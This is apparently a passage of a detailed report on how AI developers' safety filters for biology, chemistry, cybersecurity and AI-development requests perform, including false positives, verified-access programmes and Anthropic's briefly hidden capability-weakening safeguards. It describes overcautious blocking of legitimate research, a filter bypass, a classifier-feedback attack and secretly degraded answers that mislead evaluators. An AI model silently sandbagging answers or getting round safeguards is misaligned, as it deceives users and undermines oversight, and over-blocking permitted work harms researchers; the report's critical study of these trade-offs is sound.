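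Neither figure measures how often the new filter fires. The reduction probably doesn't apply evenly across subjects, because virology is still restricted. If it did, the share blocked among the biology, chemistry, medicine and virology questions that seconds0 tried in June would fall from 72% to about 11%.

Anthropic's announcement also gives no figure for recall, so readers can't tell whether the filter now misses more dangerous requests. If recall fell from 99% to 95%, five times as many harmful requests would get through, and the 85% figure would stay the same. Anthropic's own check makes a very large drop unlikely, but the word "generally" doesn't rule out one of this size. OpenAI published the recall of its biology monitor for ChatGPT agent, so a developer can release such a number without releasing the test. Recall figures from the same test before and after the update would show whether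 the filter now misses more.

### What stayed blocked

Since the update, Fable 5 can explain lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by August was Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

It's hard to develop a drug without those fields. Researchers have to design a molecule that acts on a target in the body, and toxicologists have to find out what dose is harmful before patients receive it. Work on antiviral drugs, vaccines against viruses and many gene therapies also involves virology. A drug company could still use Fable 5 to draft documents, but it would get the weaker model for much of the science.

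The antivenom chemist's request is still restricted, as it was in June. The chemist is missing capabilities that Anthropic has demonstrated in protein design. It gave Mythos 5.1 protein-design tools and had two outside organisations test the resulting binders in the laboratory. Across 12 targets, including a protein from Nipah virus, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic calls typical for the field. Under the rules for Fable 5.1, a member of the public who asked for the same work should get a response from Opus 5 instead.

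The filter may be less strict in practice than these rules suggest. In LatchBio's runs, Fable 5.1 never refused the zebrafish and mouse tasks, which surely included some professional-level biology. A researcher who studies zebrafish development may therefore find the model quite usable, while a virologist may find it almost unusable.

### Chemistry

At launch, Anthropic sent most chemistry requests to the weaker model along with the biology ones. But its evidence of danger came from a biology test, the one on gene-therapy viruses, and Anthropic gave no comparable result for chemistry.

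Chemistry hardly appears in the August update either. The 85% refers to biology, and the newly permitted uses that Anthropic lists are all medical or biological. The college chemistry questions that the filter blocked in seconds0's June test may well get through now, but the announcement doesn't include enough information to tell. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists one fallback model for the cyber filter and another for the biology filter but none for chemistry, so chemistry requests probably go through the biology filter and may have benefited from its retraining.

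Working chemists can expect less from a narrower filter, because so much of their work involves toxicology and molecular design. A medicinal chemist adjusts a molecule to act more strongly on its target and do less damage elsewhere in the body. Knowing which change makes a compound less toxic often means knowing which change makes it more toxic, so the filter can't easily allow one and block the other.

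It's uncertain how much Fable 5.1 would help a chemical attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a test in which specialists in chemical and biological defence tried to plan catastrophic attacks using a version with its safeguards removed. They rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could offer. Two of the chemists thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (a 3), and a third gave it 0. The biologists' median was 2, for information that saves an expert meaningful time.

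A split that wide among so few people doesn't show that chemistry is safe enough to open up, nor does it make a strong case for blocking most of it. They may have tried different scenarios. Narrower rules would still produce some false positives. Even Anthropic's 2025 filter, which covered only chemical weapons, often blocked graduate-level chemistry questions.

### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and kept Fable 5's biology safeguards, including the August improvements. The decision depended partly on two capability thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could stand in for the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

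Anthropic treats Fable 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and says it is somewhat uncertain about this. It still restricts dual-use research, as it did with Fable 5. The broad filter is therefore a precaution Anthropic took before the model reached the higher threshold, and finding that a model falls short of CB-2 doesn't mean the filter will narrow.

The evidence on that judgement is mixed. The model scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where human experts averaged 0.221. In a separate exercise, five teams of biologists used it to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The teams of general microbiologists did nearly as well as those with specialists in plant disease, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

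No expert has yet rated any Claude model as highly as a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found calculations wrong by a factor of ten and doses that were guesses, and the model rarely had original ideas. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. This suggests that the model is most useful to trained scientists, which makes filtering harder because their requests are the hardest to tell from legitimate research.

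*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) says that in September Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. The cases support Anthropic's argument that worrying requests can come from people doing real science. They don't show what the scientists intended, and research that could support a weapon could also be legitimate.

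Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, again with strong biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic decided this model hadn't reached CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have changed its mind. In one exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model, yet no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a stated cut-off, outsiders have to guess how close such results are to the threshold.

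Meanwhile, the cost of a block has changed even where the rules haven't. On Fable 5.2, as on Fable 5 since August, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. (Developers who build their own software on the model have to set up this fallback themselves.) Anthropic has published scores for all of these models on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test in which an AI agent carries out scientific research tasks:

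| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Opus 5, the fallback for biology | 29.0% |
| Fable 5 | 24.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 52.6% |
| Fable 5.2 | 74.6% |

The gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5 is small enough to be chance. On this evidence, a biologist whose request fell back in August may have lost very little. By November, the same fallback gave them a model that scored less than half as well as the one other users had. Blocked biologists were falling further behind people in other fields, though they were no worse off than before.

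These scores are for scientific research in general, so the gap in biology could be larger or smaller. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with its filters on, and Opus 5 completed any biology tasks the filters flagged. The filters can't have affected the latest result much, because Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, only slightly higher than Fable 5.2.

### Changes at OpenAI and Google

Other developers also adjust their safeguards after release. Repeat tests by Marshall and colleagues showed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became less likely to refuse risky biology questions between May and July 2026. GPT-5.5 had already been answering nearly all the harmless questions in that test, so the change affected dual-use or dangerous topics, whereas Anthropic's August update mostly unblocked everyday ones. The retest doesn't show whether OpenAI loosened a filter or changed the model itself.

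Unlike Anthropic, Google started with a permissive system on Gemini 3.1 Pro and then tightened it by adding or changing a filter, so for a time the model answered many risky questions that the filter later blocked. Anthropic's filter was strict at first, so for two months students and patients did not get the stronger model's answers to questions that Anthropic later allowed.

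## Blocks on security research and the verified access offered to defenders

In June 2026, while Anthropic was still working on a narrower biology filter, it retrained its cyber filter to block one way of getting Fable 5 to find software flaws. The company accepted that the stricter filter would interrupt ordinary programming more often, and later loosened it.

The trade-off is hard to avoid in security. Suppose a hospital engineer asks a model to check the appointment system for vulnerabilities so that the hospital can fix them before somebody steals patient records. A thief with a copy of the code would ask for the same check.

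As with the antivenom request, the text doesn't show which of them is asking. The engineer differs in having permission, usually in a contract or a manager's email that isn't available to the filter. Anthropic similarly says that legitimate penetration testing differs from the harmful kind in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

Blocking all security research would hurt defenders. Anthropic cites a long-held view in the security community that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. But attackers can study a published flaw and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Anthropic therefore treats finding a flaw more leniently than exploiting it.

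### Anthropic's four categories

In July 2026, Anthropic published the categories that Fable 5's cyber filter is trained to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, writing malware, sabotaging power or water systems, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
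| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, incident response, taking malware apart, education | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledges that some of the work it prohibits is routine for defenders, but it blocks this work because the same actions are common in real attacks and can do great harm. The boundaries can also be very fine. For example, taking a piece of malware apart counts as benign, but modifying it so that it runs in a test laboratory is prohibited.

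The July rules on finding flaws were especially hard for users to apply. Anthropic wanted to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but nobody can know whether a flaw is one of these before finding it.

Anthropic has since adopted a simpler rule, first for Opus 5 and then for Fable 5.1. Anyone may look for flaws in source code, the readable form of a program, but the filter blocks looking for them in compiled binaries, the form that a computer runs. Anthropic reasons that attackers often lack the source code, so searching binaries for flaws is more often used for attack.

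This helps the hospital engineer with the appointment system if the hospital has its source code, but not with a bedside monitor whose manufacturer supplied only the binary, although a flaw in the monitor could be more dangerous. The rule also doesn't stop attackers from targeting open-source software, since its source code is public.

The cyber filter has the same two-stage design as Anthropic's later weapons filters, but on Fable 5.1 the first stage escalates anything it flags as cyber-related. Most of a security engineer's work probably goes to the second classifier, so the outcome depends on how well that classifier distinguishes defence from attack.

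When a request to Fable 5.1 is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead in most products. With other Claude models, the response may stop. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* reproduces a Claude Code error that says the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy" and links to an application for verified access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation, although the error message sounds like an accusation.

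### How OpenAI divides the work

OpenAI sorts security work mainly by who may do it. Its verified-access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI lists threat modelling, secure code review and patching as uses for ordinary accounts. It lists malware analysis, incident response and checking reported vulnerabilities under Blue, and advanced security assessments under Red.

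OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy prohibits dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond the scope of that authorisation. Whether work is allowed therefore depends on authorisation, which the filter can't check. OpenAI says a request can trigger a safety message because it is "too ambiguous to safely complete". The system may then block the request, slow it down or send it to a fallback model, and developers may see a "cyber_policy" error. Separately, the model may write its own refusal.

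As in biology, the two companies set different limits. Anthropic's rules class investigating a break-in as benign, while OpenAI lists incident response under Blue, so OpenAI may intend to block it on ordinary accounts.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) says the filters on OpenAI's public models "block most cybersecurity prompts". The article gives no measurement to support this claim, which is hard to reconcile with the uses OpenAI lists for ordinary accounts.

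### Blocks on ordinary defensive work

Anthropic made its filter stricter in June because of a government order. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filter. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

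Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also find them, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had allowed only routine defensive work. It still trained the stricter classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

By its own account, Anthropic increased false positives to stop something it considered nearly harmless. It had an interest in playing down the bypass, though outsiders can check a comparison with public models. The episode also suggests that cyber filters tend to block too much rather than too little because a bypass led the government to act within days of the launch, while a programmer who loses an afternoon to a false positive can only file a complaint.

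Users had complained about false positives before Fable 5. On 3 June 2026, yurukusa, a heavy user of Claude Code who maintains an independent guide to its faults, described blocks on people installing software on their own circuit boards, auditing their own systems and hardening their own programs. Like the bug reports about Fable 5, the guide doesn't show how common such blocks were.

Malware analysis is a clearer case because Anthropic acknowledges the problem. In its July list, the company calls taking malware apart benign, but in an October version of its help page, it warned that the filter might interrupt malware analysis and advised affected professionals to apply for verified access. Unless the rules changed in between, analysts may have to pass an identity check to reliably do work that the rules allow everyone to do.

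Teaching seems to be blocked less often, at least when it consists of plain questions. In the June test by seconds0, Fable 5's filter blocked none of the 15 computer-security exam questions, although Anthropic has since made the filter stricter. Students will probably run into some blocks in "capture the flag" contests, where players break into systems that the organisers made vulnerable on purpose. These contests can involve both education, which Anthropic counts as benign, and writing exploits, which it counts as high-risk.

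### What the measurements cover

To test how often Fable 5.1 blocks defensive work, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic to Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic attributes the extra blocks to a wider safety margin, which it chose because Fable 5.1 is better at cyber tasks.

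Real traffic is a good basis for such a test, but limiting it to purely defensive sessions makes the test easier, because this probably leaves out many mixed sessions, which a filter is most likely to misclassify. In a mixed session, for example, an engineer might reproduce an attack to check that a patch works.

A second test covered searching for vulnerabilities. On source code, Fable 5.1 blocked requests less often than Fable 5 and about as often as Opus 5. Sonnet 5's filter missed some requests involving binaries, which it is supposed to block.

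Anthropic claims 60% fewer false positives, but Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that "some users" could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Interventions include justified blocks, so the two figures measure different things, and "some users" suggests that not everyone benefits equally. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

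Anthropic counts high-risk dual-use work as harmful for ordinary users, so results on harmful requests also matter to defenders. Fable 5.1's filter got the top score on Anthropic's test of such requests. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. These results are strong for safety, but they mean that Fable 5.1 will be of almost no use for the core of a penetration tester's job without verified access.

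### How much a blocked defender loses

The loss depends on whether the person needs to find flaws or exploit them. Anthropic tested its models on both tasks with the filters off. In one test, based on Google's OSS-Fuzz project, the models had to find a flaw in open-source software and develop it as far as they could. In the other, they had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. The Opus 4.8 figures come from Anthropic's report on Opus 5.

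| Model | Found a flaw in open-source software | Wrote a full exploit for Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, the cyber fallback for Fable 5.1 | 38.5% | 8.8% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 88.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 98.0% |

A wrongful block on Fable 5.1 therefore considerably hinders the hospital engineer, because the fallback finds flaws only about half as often. But Opus 5 found them as often as the Mythos models did, and its filter triggers less often than Fable 5.1's. On these results, someone who only wants to find and fix flaws in source code could use Opus 5 and lose very little. The Mythos models stand out at writing exploits, a capability that penetration testers need and that Anthropic most wants to keep from attackers.

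The first test checks for crashes caused by memory errors, so its results may not apply to other flaws, such as a web page that shows one patient's records to another patient.

### Who can get looser filters

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer verified access in tiers. These are the terms as of late November and early December 2026:

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities and patches |
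| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Penetration testing, writing exploits, controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing exploits and offensive tools |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

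### OpenAI's Daybreak

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan, stricter account security and a physical security key, according to OpenAI. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must also pass an identity check that includes government ID. Organisations describe their security work and the tasks they want to support. Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval, and support staff can't overturn a failed verification.

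Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only Red loosens the safeguards. Individuals can't apply for Red, so independent researchers can't use OpenAI's strongest general models with looser filters.

Red also includes GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work. A newer one, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval.

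Even in Red, members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers. Daybreak is off by default in OpenAI's coding app, so approved users who forget to turn it on are still subject to the ordinary filter and may be blocked.

OpenAI has no separate application route for academics. They can apply for Blue as individuals, but it is unclear whether a university qualifies for Red, which OpenAI describes as open to "approved business and enterprise organizations". A university's lawyers may also be unwilling to accept the legal terms for one research group. An organisation has to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over a breach of the access terms, and OpenAI removes the usual limits on the customer's liability.

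OpenAI also removed access from some individual Blue users because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme had a single level of access until October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now sets out three tiers, each with looser cyber filters on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Under these terms, individuals with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic otherwise reserves for verified organisations. This is more generous than OpenAI's offer, because an independent researcher can use Anthropic's strongest public model with a looser filter.

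Individuals need a paid plan and government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they meet security requirements, which become stricter on 15 December 2026. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days.

Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A company's own testing team has to document the company's security programme and show its skill through certifications, published work or a redacted report. It must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The target for a decision is two weeks, but high demand is currently slowing reviews.

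That confirmation is the closest either company comes to checking permission, but it still depends on the applicant's honesty. Anthropic can verify that a testing firm exists and employs qualified people, but not that a given hospital hired it, so verification mainly makes misuse easier to trace. Anthropic also relies on monitoring, and requires most members to let it retain their data.

Anthropic is clearer than OpenAI that universities can apply as organisations. For Red Team Access, however, it describes the evidence it wants from in-house testing teams, security firms and government teams. A university's own security staff could count as an in-house team, but a professor who studies new kinds of exploit doesn't fit any of the three categories well. That professor could still get Defense Access, but it isn't designed for developing exploits.

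Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference, among other things. The biology filter also stays in place. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a penetration-testing firm needs a second approval to work for clients.

Some legitimate organisations won't get verified access. In an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. It also considered whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access. These concerns are reasonable, but they mean an honest defender can be denied access because of where they work.

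In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to wrongly decline some eligible applicants for verified access, and that the safeguards might still block approved users' legitimate work. The current terms repeat the warning about blocked work. Helton's application succeeded within a few days, but the approval for dual-use work came with a caveat.

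### Project Glasswing and access without a chat window

Project Glasswing is older and far more selective. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure the world's most critical software, and later gave them Mythos 5. The company wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had similarly capable models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

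Existing members now move into Specialized Access. New applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together. Individuals can't apply, and a university would need the same authority. Anthropic thinks even most operators of critical infrastructure don't need this tier, because their work is defensive.

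Anthropic also offers a way to use Mythos that requires less trust in the user. Claude Security, a tool for customers on its Enterprise plan, uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer never writes to Mythos directly, so they can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

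This may be the best option for the hospital engineer if the hospital has an Enterprise plan, because the tool does the permitted task and can't easily be steered towards a prohibited one. It is much less useful to a researcher studying how attacks work, because that research consists largely of questions that users can't ask the tool.

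## Blocks on AI safety and machine-learning research

AI safety researchers have the same problem as penetration testers, because they have to ask a model to do something dangerous to find out whether it can. Many also study how models are trained, and Anthropic has restricted some of that work too since June 2026. At first it did this by weakening Fable 5's answers without telling the user.

### When a safety test looks like misuse

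Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes tests that would look alarming if they came from a stranger. In one, the model has to design DNA fragments that evade the screening meant to catch dangerous orders for synthetic DNA. Anthropic ran this test on a "helpful-only" version of the model, with the harmlessness safeguards removed. If a university team tried it on Fable 5, it would be making the kind of request the biology filter is designed to block, even if the team only wanted to measure the risk.

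A filter can also change a test's result without stopping it. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the command-line test, while Mythos 5, the same model with looser filters, scored 88%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's runs, a filter fired and Opus 4.8 finished the task. The gap is small because Opus 4.8 scores 82.7% by itself.

Most questions on a test of dangerous abilities might trigger a filter, so the team would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8. The results would show what an ordinary user can get from the product, but not what an attacker could do after getting past the filters.

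Another filter affects research on how models reason. Models like Fable 5 write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers look in that text for signs of deception or signs that the model has noticed it is being tested. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the full text because a competitor could train a model on it. According to Anthropic's developer guide, common triggers include a "scratchpad" that the model has to fill in before it answers and a running log of its reasoning. Alignment experiments often use such scratchpads.

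These blocks have no recommended fallback model. Researchers can still request a summary of the reasoning, but a summary may leave out the sentence they are looking for.

The models' own refusals seem to be a smaller obstacle. Anthropic tested its models on single requests for coding help with a clear AI safety purpose. Mythos 5 refused less often than any earlier Claude model in the test, and Fable 5 refused only slightly more often than Mythos 5. But this is an easy test, because requests in real safety work don't always make their purpose clear. It also counts only refusals, so it would have missed the weakened answers that Fable 5 gave to some AI researchers at its launch.

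### The hidden limits on Fable 5

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 didn't mention the limits on AI development. They appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card.

Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post from the day after the release, reproduces the original. The safeguards applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", which means building the most advanced language models. Anthropic gave three examples:

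- pretraining pipelines, the software for the first and largest stage of training
- distributed training infrastructure, which spreads the training over many chips
- the design of machine-learning accelerators, the chips themselves

Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and the user would get no notice. Anthropic said it could weaken the answers by changing the prompt before the model processed it, by adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction) to the model's internal activations, or by using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights.

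Anthropic estimated that the capability limits on Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The card included the traffic figure at launch, and Goldman (2026) reported the same figure at the time in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The revised card doesn't include it.

The 0.03% includes requests that Anthropic meant to weaken. It is also an average over all traffic, so it is a poor guide to what a machine-learning laboratory would have experienced. If the affected organisations produced 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguards would have weakened 30% of their requests. They may well have produced more, which would lower the share, but it could still have been far above 0.03%.

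### Why Anthropic restricted AI development

Anthropic said its main concern was that Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally strong safeguards. It noted that recent models could speed up their own development, and admitted it was unsure how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. A technical safeguard would also limit companies that ignored the ban.

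After the change became controversial, Anthropic added a national security argument. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026) that the US and its allies have an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs them. The safeguards were meant to keep adversaries from using Claude to catch up, for example by optimising their own chips.

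Anthropic's tests suggest that Mythos 5 had a real but limited effect on AI research. Anthropic found that the model wasn't close to replacing its research staff, especially the senior ones, and that AI hadn't produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. A smaller speed-up could still matter to a rival, so the concern has some basis. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hold back its competitors, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that critics suspected this was the real motive.

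### The objections

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, objected that evaluators could no longer tell a model's failure from interference by its developer. Suppose a university team asks Fable 5 to speed up the training of a small language model, and Fable 5 succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts. The team might report that Fable 5 is fairly weak at AI research. If the safeguards had weakened half of the 40 attempts, that conclusion could be badly wrong, and the team couldn't tell from the answers.

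Visible blocks, by contrast, can be recorded. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, records when a Claude filter has declined a request and which policy area triggered it, according to the institute's documentation. Evaluators can then exclude those attempts or report them separately. If the safeguards were hidden, they would need access to the same model without them.

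This matters for safety because governments and the public rely partly on outside tests to learn how capable a model is. An evaluator who unknowingly tests a weakened model will underestimate the full model's capabilities. Anthropic can still use the full model, so the error would be largest for people who depend on outside evidence.

Hidden changes can also affect more than their target. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of these safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures, accompanied by signs of distress. It says it tracked the problem and that the launched version did not increase those signs. An outside researcher who saw strange reasoning in Fable 5 would still have had to consider whether the model or the safeguard caused it.

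Some safety researchers reacted by avoiding the model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes conversations with friends in the field, almost none of whom could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguards. Research on making models safer during training uses much of the same software as research on making them more capable. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, can also be close to the boundary of what the safeguards block. The conversations took place over a single day, so they are evidence of early caution, not of a lasting loss of research.

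The post also argues that users who see a wrongful block can complain, and the developer can use their complaints to improve the filter. If the block is hidden, the developer gets no complaints and has less reason to fix anything. The safeguard could also grow broader over time without anyone outside noticing.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself, so making the safeguards visible doesn't answer them. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic's approach was backwards, because the company with the best model was still using it for frontier research while holding everyone else back. He thought this would advance the frontier and also concentrate power. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

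### Which filter caught David Manheim

David Manheim, an AI safety researcher, complained that Fable 5 had paused alignment queries. Although alignment is a branch of AI research, the safeguards on AI development probably didn't cause the pauses, because at launch they let conversations continue and made the answers worse.

A visible pause must have come from one of the other filters. Anthropic's launch documentation lists three categories for visible blocks: offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The last seems most likely to catch questions about alignment, but the pause alone doesn't show which filter caused it. If the user asked for none of these things, the block was an ordinary false positive.

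Manheim's case is therefore evidence that the visible filters interfered with safety research, but it doesn't show how often the hidden safeguards did. Users couldn't have measured that, because they couldn't tell an answer weakened by the safeguards from any other poor answer.

### The reversal, and whether hidden safeguards can be narrower

Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it did for biology and cybersecurity, and give developers a reason for each refusal. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and updated the system card on 11 June.

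In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguards. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what it blocks, so a visible one has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

Blocking requests without notice can, in principle, reduce false positives. Suppose a filter scores a rival developer's request at 0.9 and a harmless interpretability question at 0.6, so a threshold of 0.8 blocks only the first. If every block comes with a notice, the rival can keep rewording the request until it gets through, perhaps at a score of 0.55. To stop that, the filter's developer would have to lower the threshold to 0.5, which would also block the interpretability question. Without a notice, the rival may never realise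 that rewording would help, and the threshold can stay at 0.8.

(The scores are invented, but attackers do use this kind of feedback. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points to an automated attack from UK AISI that improved its prompts according to whether Anthropic's classifiers had flagged them.)

One problem with this argument is that the companies Anthropic most wanted to slow down are also good at measuring models. One reader of the post argued that a determined state or company would soon learn to recognise the pattern of weak answers. Another replied that this is hard for somebody who has never seen the model at full strength. The second reader has a point, but a rival could still compare Fable 5's answers with those of other models. A lone academic would find that much harder, so secrecy may have worked best against the people Anthropic was least worried about.

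A count of false positives also doesn't measure how much harm each one does. A researcher who gets a visible fallback knows that Opus 4.8 wrote the answer and can check it or try another model. A hidden false positive may lead the researcher to spend a week on a poor idea or publish a wrong result, so ten hidden errors could easily do more damage than fifty visible ones.

Finally, "very few false positives" was Anthropic's own estimate for a system whose mistakes users couldn't report. Outsiders had no way to check it.

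There is little evidence from after the reversal. Anthropic warned Goldman that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Soon after, a reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking and trying to fix the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. That looks like a false positive, since correcting a paper is quite different from building a frontier model. The reader added that the answer was good and that they knew about the switch only because of the notice.

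One case can't show that the rate rose. A comparison would have been difficult anyway, because the hidden safeguards and their first visible replacement were in public use for only about three days combined before Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June to comply with the government's export controls.

### What has changed since June

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the filter still runs on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and now also runs on Opus 5.5, but not on Opus 5. Flagged requests now go to Opus 5. A machine-learning researcher can therefore avoid the filter by choosing Opus 5, but would give up Fable 5.2's large lead on scientific research tasks.

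Anthropic's current examples of restricted work are distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design, and writing kernels for certain non-standard chips. A kernel is a small program that performs a calculation directly on a chip. Restricting kernel work fits the national security argument, since a country cut off from the leading chips would need good software for its own. Pretraining pipelines are no longer among the examples, but the list isn't complete, so Anthropic may still restrict them.

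Under this wording, most safety research should be allowed. Interpretability work on an existing model involves none of the three examples, so blocking it would be a false positive. A team testing safer ways to pretrain a large model might need distributed training software, and blocking that request would be intended. The filter cannot reliably determine whether the software will train a safer model or simply a stronger one.

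By September, Anthropic's help page listed this filter, which covers AI development, among those with the lowest false-positive rates. In its developer guide, Anthropic refers to "low volumes of false positives". The volume could be low even if the rate is not, because few people ask about accelerator design. Anthropic gives no number for either, and it warns in the guide that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the filter.

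If the rate really is low, the case for hiding such safeguards is weaker, because Anthropic would have shown that a few months of work can make a visible filter accurate. Its original argument would then apply only to the launch, when the company didn't want to wait for that work.

Anthropic charges for requests that its AI-development filter blocks before any output, but not for cyber blocks at the same stage. It says the charge helps disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. A researcher whose request is wrongly flagged as AI development therefore pays for both the blocked request and the fallback model's answer.

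Evaluators now have the information that Kapoor wanted, but they can miss some of it if they count only fallback markers. When a team's software uses Anthropic's automatic fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. These answers don't carry the marker because no filter declined those requests. Each response still includes the name of the model that wrote it, so a team should check that name for every answer to avoid crediting Fable with some of Opus 5's work.

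### Can safety researchers get an exemption?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish a way for AI safety researchers to apply for looser filters. Both companies support outside research, but the programmes open to applicants offer either free use of the ordinary models or looser filters in another field.

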